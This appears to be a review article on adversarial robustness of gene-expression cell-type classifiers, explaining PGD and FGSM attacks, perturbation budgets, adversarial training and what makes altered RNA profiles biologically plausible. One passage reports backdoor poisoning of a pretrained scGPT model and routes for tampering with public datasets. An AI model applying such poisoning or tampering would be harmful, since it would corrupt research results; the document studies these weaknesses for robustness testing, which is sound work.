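# Adversarial attacks on gene-expression classifiers under biological constraints

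## Gene-expression classifiers and what it means to attack one

A gene-expression classifier is a program that takes the measured activity of many genes in a cell or tissue sample and returns a label, such as "B cell" or "malignant". A gene is active, or expressed, when the cell copies it into RNA, and the amount of RNA is the measure of its activity. The list of these measurements, one number per gene, is called the expression profile. Biologists use these classifiers mostly to identify cell types, because datasets now contain thousands or millions of cells and labelling them by hand is slow and inconsistent between experts.

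An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a classifier's input, meant to produce a wrong output. The technique comes from image recognition, where changes too small to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. On expression data, researchers use it mainly to test robustness. They usually choose projected gradient descent (PGD), which shifts many genes at once in small steps. Other attacks edit a single gene, or change as many genes as possible while keeping the label the same. What these tests can show depends on how the expression profile was produced and which genes the classifier uses.

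### From RNA counts to an expression profile

Bulk RNA sequencing measures a piece of tissue, so each value combines the RNA of many cells. Single-cell RNA sequencing (scRNA-seq) counts the RNA molecules of each gene in each cell separately. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), with over 20,000 tumour and matched normal samples, and GTEx, a collection of healthy tissue samples, both hold bulk data. Papers on attacks do not always distinguish the two types. *FIMBA* (Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi, 2024) describes its data as single-cell, which is true of its COVID-19 lung dataset but not of its cancer dataset, which combines data from TCGA, GTEx and a paediatric cancer collection.

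A single-cell profile consists largely of zeros. Some mean that the gene was silent, and others are dropouts, where the measurement missed RNA that was in the cell. Ianevski, Giri and Aittokallio (2022), in *Fully-automated and ultra-fast cell-type identification using specific marker combinations*, put dropout rates at up to 80%. A gene that only a tenth of the cells express still gives a positive number in bulk data, but in single-cell data it gives many zeros and a few small counts.

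Raw counts need several rounds of processing. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019) lists them in order: quality control, normalisation, data correction, gene selection and dimensionality reduction. Quality control discards cells that look damaged or mismeasured. For PBMC3k, a dataset of about 2,700 human blood cells used throughout this literature, *adverSCarial* (Fievet, Broséus and colleagues, 2025) excluded cells with fewer than 200 or more than 2,500 detected genes.

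Log-normalisation then makes cells comparable. Suppose a cell has 5,000 RNA molecules, 5 of them from gene A. Dividing 5 by the total and multiplying by 10,000 gives 10, and the natural logarithm of one plus 10 is 2.40. A single molecule would give 1.10, and none would give 0. Because of the division, each gene's value depends on the counts of all the others. If someone adds 500 molecules of gene B to the raw counts, the total rises to 5,500 and gene A's value drops to 2.31, even though its count is unchanged. Editing gene B after normalisation doesn't change gene A's value.

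Next, the analyst keeps the genes that vary most between cells, often one or two thousand of them, and converts each value to a z-score by subtracting the gene's mean over all cells and dividing by the gene's standard deviation. For a gene with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a zero becomes −1. If a classifier takes only the selected genes, editing any other gene affects its input only by changing the cell's total.

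Clustering usually follows. The software links each cell to the cells with the most similar profiles and divides the resulting network into groups. Many pipelines then give every cell in a cluster the same label. This is convenient, but a cluster may contain a mixture of cell types, as Nguyen and Griss (2022) point out in *scAnnotatR*. A cell's label can also depend on the other cells in its cluster.

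### How classifiers use the genes

Some classifiers use lists of marker genes, whose high or low expression helps identify a cell type. scType, built by Ianevski and colleagues, scores each cluster of cells against a database of positive markers, which the cell type should express, and negative markers, which it should not. Plasma cells, for example, express CD138 and lack the common B-cell markers CD19 and CD20. A gene on neither list does not directly affect the score.

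CHETAH compares cells with a labelled reference dataset. It arranges the reference cell types in a tree and works down from the top, choosing a branch by correlation over the genes that best separate the types. According to the review *Computational modelling of cell identity*, it can stop at a broad lineage when the evidence does not support a more specific type. scAnnotatR also uses a tree, with a support vector machine (SVM) for each cell type. For example, only cells that pass the "B cell" classifier go on to the "plasma cell" classifier below it. A linear SVM multiplies each gene's expression by a weight and uses the sum to separate one type from all the others.

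Random forests and neural networks spread their decisions over far more genes. Fievet and colleagues built and tested one of each. Their forest, scRF, has 500 decision trees, and every branching point in a tree compares one gene's value with a threshold. Raising a value that is already above the threshold has no effect at that point. Their network, scMLP, passes the profile through layers of weighted sums. Because the weights multiply the input, an extreme value in one gene can outweigh the rest.

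Pretrained single-cell models are larger neural networks that developers first train on huge unlabelled datasets and then adapt to a task such as naming cell types. *Unveiling potential threats* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes scGPT and scBERT, which model the expression measurements themselves, from Geneformer, which takes a cell's genes in rank order. This distinction matters most for an attack because an edit that preserves the order leaves Geneformer's input unchanged, however much it changes the expression values.

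PGD needs a gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as each gene's value changes. Some classifiers don't have a gradient.

| Classifier | What it uses | Gradient with respect to expression |
|---|---|---|
| scType | marker lists | the tool returns scores only |
| CHETAH | correlation with a reference tree | the tool returns a type and a score only |
| scAnnotatR | a chosen list of genes, weighted | exists in principle, through the SVM's weights |
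| Random forest | thresholds on many genes | none that PGD can use |
| Neural network | weighted sums over all input genes | yes |
| scGPT, scBERT | expression values | yes, unless a processing step first sorts the values into bins |
| Geneformer | rank order of genes | inside the network, but not back through the ranking |

A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023), in *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, faced this problem when they wanted to attack SingleCellNet, a published classifier that uses a random forest. They replaced the forest with an SVM and attacked that version, so they did not test the original SingleCellNet.

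Fievet and colleagues count SVMs among the classifiers that gradient methods cannot be applied to, while Sadria and colleagues chose an SVM because it suits such methods. The mathematics supports Sadria and colleagues in the case of a linear SVM, since the gradient of its score is its list of weights. An attacker with access to those weights therefore has the gradient.

### Access and the perturbation budget

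A white-box attack uses the model's internals, such as its gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. White-box access can be easy to get. The experiments in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* used public copies of scGPT and Geneformer with their internal layers exposed, and anyone can download the same files.

Black-box attacks differ in the information they require. An attacker searching for a single gene that flips a label needs to know only whether the label changed. Estimating a gradient also requires the classifier's numerical scores. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi call their attack black-box because it does not use the model's parameters, but they assume access to the dataset because much expression data is already public.

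Most attacks also work under a perturbation budget, a limit on how far the altered profile may lie from the original. Write the original as *x*, the altered profile as *x′* and the list of differences as *δ* = *x′* − *x*. Three measures of the size of *δ* are common:

- the L0 norm is the number of genes that changed;
- the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
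- the L-infinity norm is the largest change in any one gene.

Suppose a profile has three genes with log-normalised values (1.2, 0.0, 2.4).

| Altered profile | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.0, 2.0) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| (1.6, 0.4, 2.0) | 3 | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| (1.2, 3.0, 2.4) | 1 | 3.00 | 3.0 |

An L-infinity budget of 0.4 allows the edits in the first two rows but not the one in the last row, while an L0 budget of one gene allows only the last. The contrast grows with realistic numbers of genes. Shifting each of 2,500 genes by 0.4 gives an L2 distance of 0.4 × √2,500 = 20, nearly seven times that of the edit in the last row. Whether the single large edit counts as the bigger change therefore depends on the norm.

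The budget's units depend on how the data are processed. On z-scores, an L-infinity budget of 1 lets each gene's value change by up to one standard deviation. That is a tiny change in RNA for a gene that barely varies, but it may be a large one for a highly variable gene. There is no agreed value for the budget. Sadria and colleagues looked for one that clearly lowered accuracy without disturbing the overall arrangement of the cells on a two-dimensional map. However, the clusters can stay in place on such a map even if individual altered cells are unrealistic.

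A person can look at an altered image and confirm that a cat is still a cat, but nobody can check a list of 2,500 numbers that way, so attacks use a perturbation budget as an imperfect substitute for human judgement. *Cellular State Transformations using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a study of human tissue samples, points out that attacks on images aim for small perturbations, whereas a real move from one tissue state to a very different one may need a large shift in expression.

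A budget on the profile also does not limit changes outside it. In *CohortHijack*, Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) removed other cells from the dataset and left the target cell unchanged, so *δ* is zero under every norm and even the strictest budget would have allowed the attack. Their targets were cells that the pipeline had labelled correctly but with lower confidence. On Paul15, a public single-cell dataset, their most successful search changed the labels of 24.33% of these targets under a linear SVM. The successful attempts removed a median of 0.64% of the cells. Removing cells changed no labels when the influence of neighbouring cells was set to zero. Because the targets were deliberately chosen as weak cases, the 24.33% rate is a poor guide to how vulnerable the average cell is.

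### Who could alter a profile

Fievet and colleagues consider technical, biological and intentional sources of altered input. Technical error includes dropout, systematic differences between laboratories or sequencing runs, and miscalculations that leave absurd values in the matrix. Biological variation can cause misclassification without any technical error or tampering. For example, Nguyen and Griss found that their plasma-cell classifier mislabelled a group of fibroblasts in melanoma when they ran it without the B-cell classifier above it. These fibroblasts express SDC1, the gene for the plasma-cell marker CD138.

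A classifier receives the same kind of numbers whether a change comes from tampering, measurement error or biology, so an attack can serve as a test for all three. But a tamperer picks the genes that do the most damage, while dropout mostly affects weakly expressed genes, regardless of how the classifier uses them. A successful attack therefore shows that a harmful change exists, but not how often error or biology will produce it.

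Feng and colleagues list several ways someone could deliberately tamper with the data. A company hired to do the sequencing could alter the data before delivering it. An intruder could change a public dataset on the server that hosts it, and someone could intercept and change the file as it is downloaded over an unencrypted connection. Researchers could also alter their own data at any step, even after quality control. The usual safeguard for downloads is to compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one the publisher gives, but Feng and colleagues find that single-cell researchers often skip this step.

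Their own experiments use the same access to plant a backdoor, which corrupts the model during training. They altered and relabelled cells equal to 5% of a training set, and the scGPT model they trained on it gave the attacker's chosen label to 97.6% of test cells that carried the same alteration. PGD and the other attacks on profiles change only the inputs to a trained model.

All these routes are hypothetical as far as these studies show. Feng and colleagues, Fievet and colleagues, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi, Sadria and colleagues, and Vashagh and Vashagh report no real case of someone tampering with expression data to change a classifier's label. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi argue that changing a single patient's record could have devastating consequences, which assumes that a classifier's output guides that patient's care. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐omics–driven precision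 medicine*, still describe technical and practical obstacles to reliable routine use of AI on such molecular data. For now, research is probably more immediately exposed than patient care.

### Two opposite failures

A classifier can fail in two ways when a profile *x* is altered to *x′*. Let *f*(*x*) be the label it gives and *t*(*x*) the true cell type. In the first failure, the label changes (*f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) although the type does not (*t*(*x′*) = *t*(*x*)), as when slight measurement noise leads the classifier to label a B cell as an endothelial cell. In the second, the type changes (*t*(*x′*) ≠ *t*(*x*)) but the label stays the same (*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)). For example, the classifier still returns "B cell" after someone replaces most of the expression values that made the profile a B cell's.

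The first comes from too much sensitivity to some genes and the second from too little sensitivity to others, and one classifier can have both. Ianevski and colleagues give an example of missing sensitivity that occurred without an attack. Naive and memory T cells express the genes CCR7 and SELL, but effector T cells do not. When scType used only positive markers, it labelled a cluster of naive T cells as effector T cells even though both genes were active in it, because without negative markers it could not count their expression against that label. Adding the two genes as negative markers for effector T cells corrected the result.

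Both definitions depend on *t*(*x′*), the true type of a profile that no one measured. It is reasonable to assume that a small change to one minor gene leaves the type unchanged. After a change to thousands of genes, the profile may match no cell type, and the classifier should then withhold the label. scType can return "unknown" when a cluster's score is low, and scAnnotatR leaves a cell unclassified if no type reaches its probability threshold, which is 0.5 by default. scMLP has no such option. Its final layer divides a total probability of one among the cell types it was trained on, so it assigns one of those types even to a profile that no cell could produce.

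## How PGD alters an expression profile and which failures it cannot reach

PGD searches for the first of these failures, in which the label changes but the cell type does not. It uses a measure of the classifier's error called the loss. For a network that returns probabilities, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the network gives a B cell a 0.9 probability of being a B cell, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the expression profile to raise it.

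### One large step or many small ones

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the profile in a single step:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *y* is the correct label and ∇*L*(*x*, *y*) is the gradient of the loss, with one entry per gene. The sign function reduces each entry to +1, −1 or 0, so the expression of every gene with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly *ε*, however much that gene affects the predicted label.

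PGD repeats the step and corrects the result each time:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

The step size *α* is how far each gene moves in one iteration, and the budget *ε* is how far it may end up from its original value. Under an L-infinity budget, the projection Proj moves any gene that has passed its limit back to that limit. In the bachelor's thesis *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (2026), Scholten starts PGD from several random points inside the budget and keeps the result with the highest loss. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) defines PGD more generally, with steps along the gradient itself and a projection for either the L2 or the L-infinity norm.

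Papers on expression data do not always distinguish *α* from *ε*. Sadria and colleagues use *α* in their formula but call *ε* the step size in the text, and Fievet and colleagues write *ε* in both places. If the two are equal and the attack starts from the original profile, each gene can take only three values (the original, the original plus *ε* and the original minus *ε*), so PGD loses most of its advantage over FGSM.

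Take the three-gene profile (1.2, 0.0, 2.4) and a classifier that computes the score

*s* = 0.8 × gene 1 − 0.5 × gene 2 + 1.0 × gene 3 − 2.6

and returns "B cell" if *s* is positive and "T cell" otherwise. The loss for a true B cell is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). At the original profile *s* is 0.76 and the gradient is (−0.25, 0.16, −0.32), so raising the loss means lowering genes 1 and 3 and raising gene 2. With a step size of 0.25 and a budget of 0.4, PGD proceeds as follows.

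| Stage | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.20 | 0.00 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| After the first iteration | 0.95 | 0.25 | 2.15 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Second iteration, before projection | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.90 | −0.39 | 0.91 |
| Second iteration, after projection | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | −0.16 | 0.78 |

The first iteration stays within the budget, so the projection changes nothing. The second would move each gene 0.5 from its original value, and the projection cuts this to 0.4. The label is now "T cell". The procedure doesn't check whether a real RNA count could give gene 2 a value of 0.4.

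FGSM with the same budget would have reached the same profile in one step, because the signs of a linear classifier's gradient are the same everywhere. In a neural network, the signs can change between steps, and PGD can then reverse the direction in which it shifts a gene's expression. In one such case, Scholten found that TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tabular data, withstood FGSM better than logistic regression, SVMs and ordinary neural networks on synthetic data at moderate to large budgets, but lost most of that advantage under PGD.

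### PGD on single-cell classifiers

Sadria and colleagues ran an early test of both attacks on single-cell classifiers. They began with simulated data so that they knew each cell's true type. The simulator, SERGIO, generates expression values from a specified network of genes that regulate one another. They used it to simulate 2,700 cells of nine types, with 1,200 genes per cell, and trained a multilayer neural network on this data that reached 98.2% accuracy.

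On the UMAP plot, a two-dimensional map used to judge the budget, the clusters stayed recognisable at FGSM budgets of about 1 to 1.2, which already lowered accuracy substantially. At 3.2, the overall arrangement broke down. In the worst case, accuracy under attack fell to about 30%.

A budget of 1.2 is larger than the intact map suggests. Moving all 1,200 genes by 1.2 puts the altered profile at an L2 distance of 1.2 × √1,200 ≈ 42 from the original. If the values are z-scores, as the preprocessing suggests, two cells picked at random are typically about √(2 × 1,200) ≈ 49 apart, so the attack moves a cell almost that far. The clusters may survive because cells of the same type have similar gradients and so move together.

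For each input, Scholten searches for the smallest *ε* at which the attack succeeds, rather than choosing a single budget. The distribution of these values across the test set shows whether a few inputs are fragile or nearly all of them are. Each value is only an upper limit, since the attack may miss a smaller change that would also work.

The real datasets gave similar results. PGD significantly reduced the network's accuracy on 18,231 cells of 14 types from the developing mouse hippocampus. Sadria and colleagues used FGSM to attack two published classifiers. In their SVM version of SingleCellNet, the attack lowered both precision (the share of cells given a label that are that type) and recall (the share of cells of a type that receive its label). The second classifier, a neural network for the Allen Brain Map, separates 75 types of brain cell using 13,944 genes. Its F1 score, which combines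 precision and recall, dropped sharply for every type.

The main text reports no comparison with random noise of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the direction of the changes and how much from their size. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this comparison as a standard check on its own version of PGD.

Later PGD results on expression profiles are scarce. In 2025, Fievet and colleagues named FGSM and PGD as the only two white-box methods applied to scRNA-seq data, and cited only Sadria and colleagues for them. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi chose genes by their importance to the model instead. Most of the newer gradient work in genomics concerns DNA sequences. *GenoArmory* (2025) includes PGD in a comparison of attacks on DNA models such as DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA, and *SafeGenes* (2025) applies FGSM with an *ε* of 0.01 to the numerical codes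 inside models that predict the effect of mutations. A budget on those codes has no equivalent in RNA counts, so neither study helps set one for an expression profile.

An older paper, *Cellular State Transformations Using Deep Learning for Precision Medicine Applications*, used a different technique, training a second network to generate the changes to bulk tissue profiles. This generator could easily push the classifier to a chosen label whatever the input, but the classifier was a fairly simple network with no defences. Together with Sadria and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that undefended neural networks trained on expression data are easy to fool, but weak evidence about how classifiers compare under PGD.

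### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked profiles, with their correct labels, to the training data. Sadria and colleagues made one altered copy of each simulated cell and retrained their network on all 5,400 profiles. Accuracy under attack rose from as low as 30% to almost 100%. When they removed 75–85% of the cells from three of the nine cell types, retraining still improved robustness for both rare and common types.

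The main text does not state whether the retrained network was attacked afresh or tested on profiles computed for the first network. Retraining changes the gradient, so profiles that fooled the old network may not fool the new one. Accuracy on those profiles can therefore be high even if a new attack would succeed.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) shows another way such a score can mislead. It measured how well models separate loans that default from loans that don't, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Training on PGD examples raised the AUC under PGD from 0.870 to 0.980, but the same model scored only 0.903 on unaltered loans. A strong attack cannot raise a model's AUC above its value on clean data, because the attack could always leave the input unchanged.

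The likely explanation is that PGD uses the correct label to choose the direction of every change. The altered record therefore contains information about its label, which a model trained on such records can learn to use. This could also explain Sadria and colleagues' near-perfect accuracy, although their accuracy on clean data was already 98.2%, which leaves less room for an increase.

The credit results also suggest that protection depends on the kind of change used in training. A model trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which sets scattered values to extremes, had an AUC of 0.869 under PGD, no better than the 0.870 of a model with no such training. The PGD-trained model had an AUC of 0.860 under that noise, below its AUC on clean data.

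Adversarial training has produced smaller gains elsewhere than the jump from 30% to nearly 100%. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) trained a neural network on FGSM examples for two cybersecurity tasks. Their robustness index averages accuracy over perturbation budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. Adversarial training raised the index by about 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered accuracy on clean data by 2–4%.

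Sadria and colleagues also used adversarial training to learn which genes the network relied on. Their simulation contained 65 genes known to determine the cell types, and they ranked the genes with six methods for explaining a network's output. For most cell types, the rankings from the adversarially trained network included more of the true key genes. This result does not depend on how they attacked the retrained network, and it suggests that the training changed which genes the network used.

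### Many small changes against one large change

A linear example shows why PGD finds some weaknesses and misses others. Suppose two linear classifiers each use 2,000 genes, and a cell loses its label once its score falls by 10. The broad classifier gives every gene a weight of 0.05. The narrow classifier gives one marker gene a weight of 2 and every other gene a weight of 0.0005. The table shows how much different changes can lower the score.

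| Change to the profile | Broad classifier | Narrow classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Every gene by 0.1, in the most harmful direction | 10 | 0.3 |
| The gene with the largest weight by 5 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Best use of an L2 budget of 5 | 11.2 | 10.0 |

With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, PGD changes the broad classifier's label (2,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 10) but not the narrow classifier's. The narrow classifier looks far more robust on this test because the budget limits each gene's change to 0.1. A change of 5 in the narrow classifier's marker is enough to lose the label, while a single gene in the broad classifier would have to change by 200 to have the same effect.

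On the log-normalised scale, an increase from 0 to 5 corresponds to about 74 RNA molecules in a cell with 5,000. A value of 200 would require more molecules than any cell could hold. The broad classifier is therefore safe from single-gene edits in practice, but the narrow one may not be.

PGD is strong because it adds up small effects. Under an L-infinity budget, the largest possible shift is *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights, so it grows with the number of genes the classifier uses. Scholten observed that TabPFN also became more vulnerable as the number of features increased. Random changes mostly cancel out. If every gene in the broad classifier moves by 0.1 up or down at random, the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × √2,000 ≈ 0.22, about 45 times smaller than PGD's. A classifier can therefore fail badly under PGD and still tolerate measurement noise that affects genes independently.

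Raising the L-infinity budget to 5 would bring the marker edit within reach, but every other gene could then move by 5 too, so a changed label would not show that one gene was enough. An L2 budget works better here because it limits the total distance. PGD without the sign function uses most of that distance on the genes with the largest weights, so an L2 budget of 5 reveals that both classifiers are vulnerable. PGD misses the marker edit in the example because the L-infinity budget is small, not because it relies on gradients.

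*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues) compared five gradient attacks on eleven datasets from finance, energy and healthcare. The L-infinity attacks changed labels more often, while the L2 attacks produced more realistic records. A study that picks its attack by success rate will therefore tend to choose the L-infinity version, which excludes large edits to single genes.

The example also shows how adversarial training could make a classifier more robust to PGD but easier to fool with a single edit. For a linear classifier, training against an L-infinity attack penalises the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 100 for the broad classifier and about 3 for the narrow one, so the training favours the narrow kind, which relies on fewer genes. Sadria and colleagues found that their retrained network relied more on key genes, which fits this account, but they did not test single-gene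 edits, and a deep network may not behave like a linear one.

### Steps too small to use the budget

PGD can also miss weaknesses inside its budget if its settings are poor. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), an earlier paper by Rajhans and Khawarey, described PGD as the stronger attack, but PGD did less damage than FGSM in its results. In their later paper, they repeated PGD with five step sizes, taking ten steps each time. The data were z-scored, as expression data often are, and the largest budget was 0.30. The results below are for a neural network that detects malicious network traffic. A lower index means a more damaging attack.

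| Attack and step size | Farthest a feature can move at a budget of 0.30 | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |
| FGSM, one step | 0.30 | 0.713 |

The network's accuracy on unaltered data was about 0.774, so PGD with the smallest step barely reduced it. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did only when the steps were large enough for ten of them to reach the edge of the perturbation budget.

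A simple explanation for the weak results is that PGD left most of the larger budgets unused, since ten steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10, a third of the 0.30 budget. Rajhans and Khawarey instead argue that the ten steps use all of the 0.30 budget, and that at small budgets the projection keeps cutting the steps short, so the attack never reaches the edge. But at small budgets the projection leaves a feature exactly at the edge, where FGSM would also put it. Z-scoring isn't the cause either, since steps that are too short would fail on any scale.

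Their advice to set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps is still an improvement, and He and colleagues use the same rule with ten steps. But under this rule, a gene that moves the wrong way even once can no longer reach the opposite edge of the allowed range. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* runs 50 iterations, starting with steps of a quarter of the budget and halving them every ten iterations. Even without the momentum it adds, these steps total nearly five times the budget, so a feature can cross the allowed range and come back.

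A PGD result on expression data is hard to interpret without the step size and the number of steps. Sadria and colleagues give neither in their main text. If their PGD used short steps, the network may be weaker than its reported accuracy implies.

### Missing and flat gradients

PGD does not change a gene whose gradient is zero, because the sign of the gradient is also zero. For random forests, one way around this is to train a neural network to imitate the forest's output probabilities, run PGD on the imitation, and then give the altered profiles to the forest. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* does this for its targets and also measures how often the imitation and the target agree on unaltered data. If they often disagree, a failed attack is weak evidence about the target.

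Rajhans and Khawarey show how much an attack that relies on gradients can overestimate the robustness of tree models, which have none. They attacked XGBoost, a classifier that adds up many decision trees, with a black-box method that estimates gradients from small changes in the input. On a dataset of phishing websites, XGBoost's robustness index was 0.980 under this attack, almost the same as its accuracy on clean data, but 0.362 under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Running the gradient method for 200 steps instead of 20 did not help, because small changes rarely crossed a threshold in the trees. A random forest on the network-traffic data had an index of 0.806 under estimated gradients and 0.184 under Square Attack.

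Neural networks can also have flat regions, because many contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. For example, a unit might compute max(0, 2*x* − 4), where *x* is the value of a single gene. Its output and gradient are both zero while *x* is below 2, but its output is 10 when *x* is 7. If PGD starts with the gene silent, the gradient gives no sign that a large increase would change the unit's output, even if the budget allows that increase. A very confident network can cause a similar problem because its loss is so close to zero that the computer may round the gradient to zero.

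Scholten's results on a dataset of breast-tumour measurements show that even when a gradient exists, it can guide an attack poorly. TabPFN appeared much more robust than logistic regression and an SVM when he attacked each model directly with FGSM and PGD. He then gave TabPFN the altered records he had computed on the two simpler models, and it misclassified nearly all of them. Harmful changes therefore existed within the budget, but TabPFN's own gradients had not led the attack to them.

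The pattern recurred clearly on a dataset of spam emails and appeared mainly at larger perturbation budgets on a sonar dataset, while results on a radar dataset were mixed. TabPFN is also recommended for at most 500 features, far fewer than most expression profiles contain. But the check takes little extra work, because anyone who has run PGD on a linear classifier can feed the same altered profiles to a neural network trained on the same genes.

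### Labels that should change but do not

The problems so far concern labels that PGD could have changed but didn't. PGD is not designed to look for the second failure from the previous section, where the cell type changes but the label stays the same. It raises the loss for the original label, and an attack succeeds only when the classifier returns a different one. If the label stays the same, the test counts the classifier as robust.

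A classifier that labels every input "B cell" has a gradient of zero, and no perturbation can change its output. Its accuracy on B cells is therefore 100% under any perturbation budget. A PGD attack would reveal no failure, even though the classifier would still output "B cell" if someone replaced the whole profile with that of a neuron.

In a linear classifier, a gene with a weight of zero can take any value without affecting the score. PGD never changes such a gene because the change would not raise the loss, so the attack can't be used to measure how much of the profile the classifier ignores. Fievet and colleagues found that they could switch on nearly all the genes in a cluster of naive B cells without changing scType's label.

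Adversarial training may make this failure more likely because it teaches a network to give a profile the same label after any change the budget allows. If the budget is large enough for some altered profiles to belong to another cell type, those profiles are mislabeled in training, and the network learns to ignore a difference it should detect.

An attack could in principle also use gradients to search for profiles that the classifier still labels "B cell" after they have stopped being a B cell's. It could move a B cell's profile towards a T cell's while using the gradient to keep the loss for "B cell" low. This would need a different objective from PGD's and an independent way to decide when the profile is no longer a B cell's.

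## What makes an altered expression profile biologically possible

An altered profile is plausible if a real cell and a real measurement could have produced it. At minimum, every value must come from a whole, non-negative number of RNA molecules, and the values must be consistent with the cell's total count, because normalisation divides by that total. A plausible profile also has realistic zeros and variation, keeps the correlations between genes that cells regulate together, and belongs to a state that cells can be in. Standard PGD does not enforce any of these conditions.

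### Whole molecules and a shared total

If a cell has 3,000 RNA molecules and its counts are scaled to a total of 10,000, one molecule of a gene becomes 3.33, and the natural logarithm of one plus 3.33 is 1.47. Two molecules give 2.04. Negative values and values between 0 and 1.47 cannot occur in this cell.

Suppose PGD raises a silent gene's value from 0 to 0.3. Reversing the formula gives (e^0.3 − 1) × 3,000 / 10,000, or about 0.1 of a molecule, which rounds to zero. The attack would have to raise the value to 0.98, or half a molecule, for the count to round up to one. Lowering the value to −0.3 would require a negative count.

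Small changes are more plausible in highly expressed genes because their possible values are closer together. In the same cell, 50 molecules of a gene give an expression value of 5.12 and 51 give 5.14. A rise of 0.3 from 5.12 corresponds to about 18 extra molecules, which a real cell could have. The gap between zero and the lowest nonzero value also depends on how many molecules the measurement captured.

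| Molecules in the cell | Value of one molecule | Value of two molecules | Molecules that a value of 0.3 would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.40 | 3.04 | 0.035 |
| 3,000 | 1.47 | 2.04 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.35 |
| 50,000 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 1.75 |

An L-infinity budget of 0.3 therefore allows an attack to add a molecule to a silent gene in the largest of these cells but not in the other three.

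Converting the values to z-scores shifts and rescales the gaps between possible values but doesn't remove them. For a gene with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, zero becomes −1 and one molecule in the 3,000-molecule cell becomes 1.93. An FGSM budget of 1.2, which Sadria and colleagues found damaging, would raise this gene from −1 to 0.2, which corresponds to a quarter of a molecule in that cell.

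The shared total also fixes the sum of the scaled counts. If *x*ⱼ is the log-normalised value of gene *j*, then e^*x*ⱼ − 1, summed over all genes, always equals 10,000. Raising one silent gene to 1.47 after normalisation makes the sum 10,003.3, which no real count data can produce. If a classifier uses only selected genes, the sum over those genes can be anything up to 10,000.

A cell's total molecule count also limits edits that copy real values from other cells, as percentile edits do. A value of 1.47 corresponds to one molecule in a cell with 3,000 molecules, but in a cell with 1,000 it would correspond to a third of a molecule, which is impossible.

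### Noise, shared regulation and real cell states

A cell with exactly one RNA molecule from each of 3,000 genes would satisfy both rules, but counts in real cells vary widely between genes. They also vary between measurements because sequencing captures only a sample of the RNA.

In *LeCellModel*, Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) imitate this sampling when training a network to represent cell states. They make several copies of each cell and redraw the raw counts from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, before normalising them. The redrawn counts are whole numbers with a matching total, so the copies meet the two arithmetic rules automatically. They left this step out for their largest datasets.

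Under a Poisson distribution, a gene that averages one molecule has none in 37% of measurements, one in 37% and two or more in 26%. In the 3,000-molecule cell, going from one molecule to none lowers the gene's value by 1.47. Natural noise in weakly expressed genes therefore causes large changes in scattered genes, whereas PGD shifts nearly every gene a little. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 rules out most of the changes that noise makes to weakly expressed genes.

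The tenth of a molecule from the earlier example makes sense as an average. If a gene averages 0.1 molecules per cell, about 90% of the cells have none. PGD instead gives a small value to every silent gene with a nonzero gradient, which can leave an altered profile with hardly any exact zeros. Edits to a whole cluster can also distort variation, because giving every cell the same value for a gene removes the differences between cells in that gene's expression.

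Correlation between genes is harder to write down as a rule. A cell often switches on groups of genes together, but PGD sets each gene's direction from that gene's gradient and may raise one member of a group while lowering another. *Beyond Independent Genes* (2026) argues that even large pretrained single-cell models may not preserve the correlations between such groups when predicting a cell's response to a perturbation. Most of these models treat the genes as a flat list and do not enforce coordination, so their predictions are a doubtful standard for judging whether an altered profile is realistic.

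The strictest requirement is that the profile as a whole matches a possible cell state. Nobody has a complete list of those states, so a test has to use the cells in a dataset to estimate which profiles are typical. Karin and colleagues do this with a network whose outputs are pushed towards a bell-shaped distribution during training. The network's sensitivity to small changes around a profile then gives a relative measure of how typical the profile is. This score has a gradient with respect to each gene's expression, so an attack could in principle use it to penalise unusual profiles.

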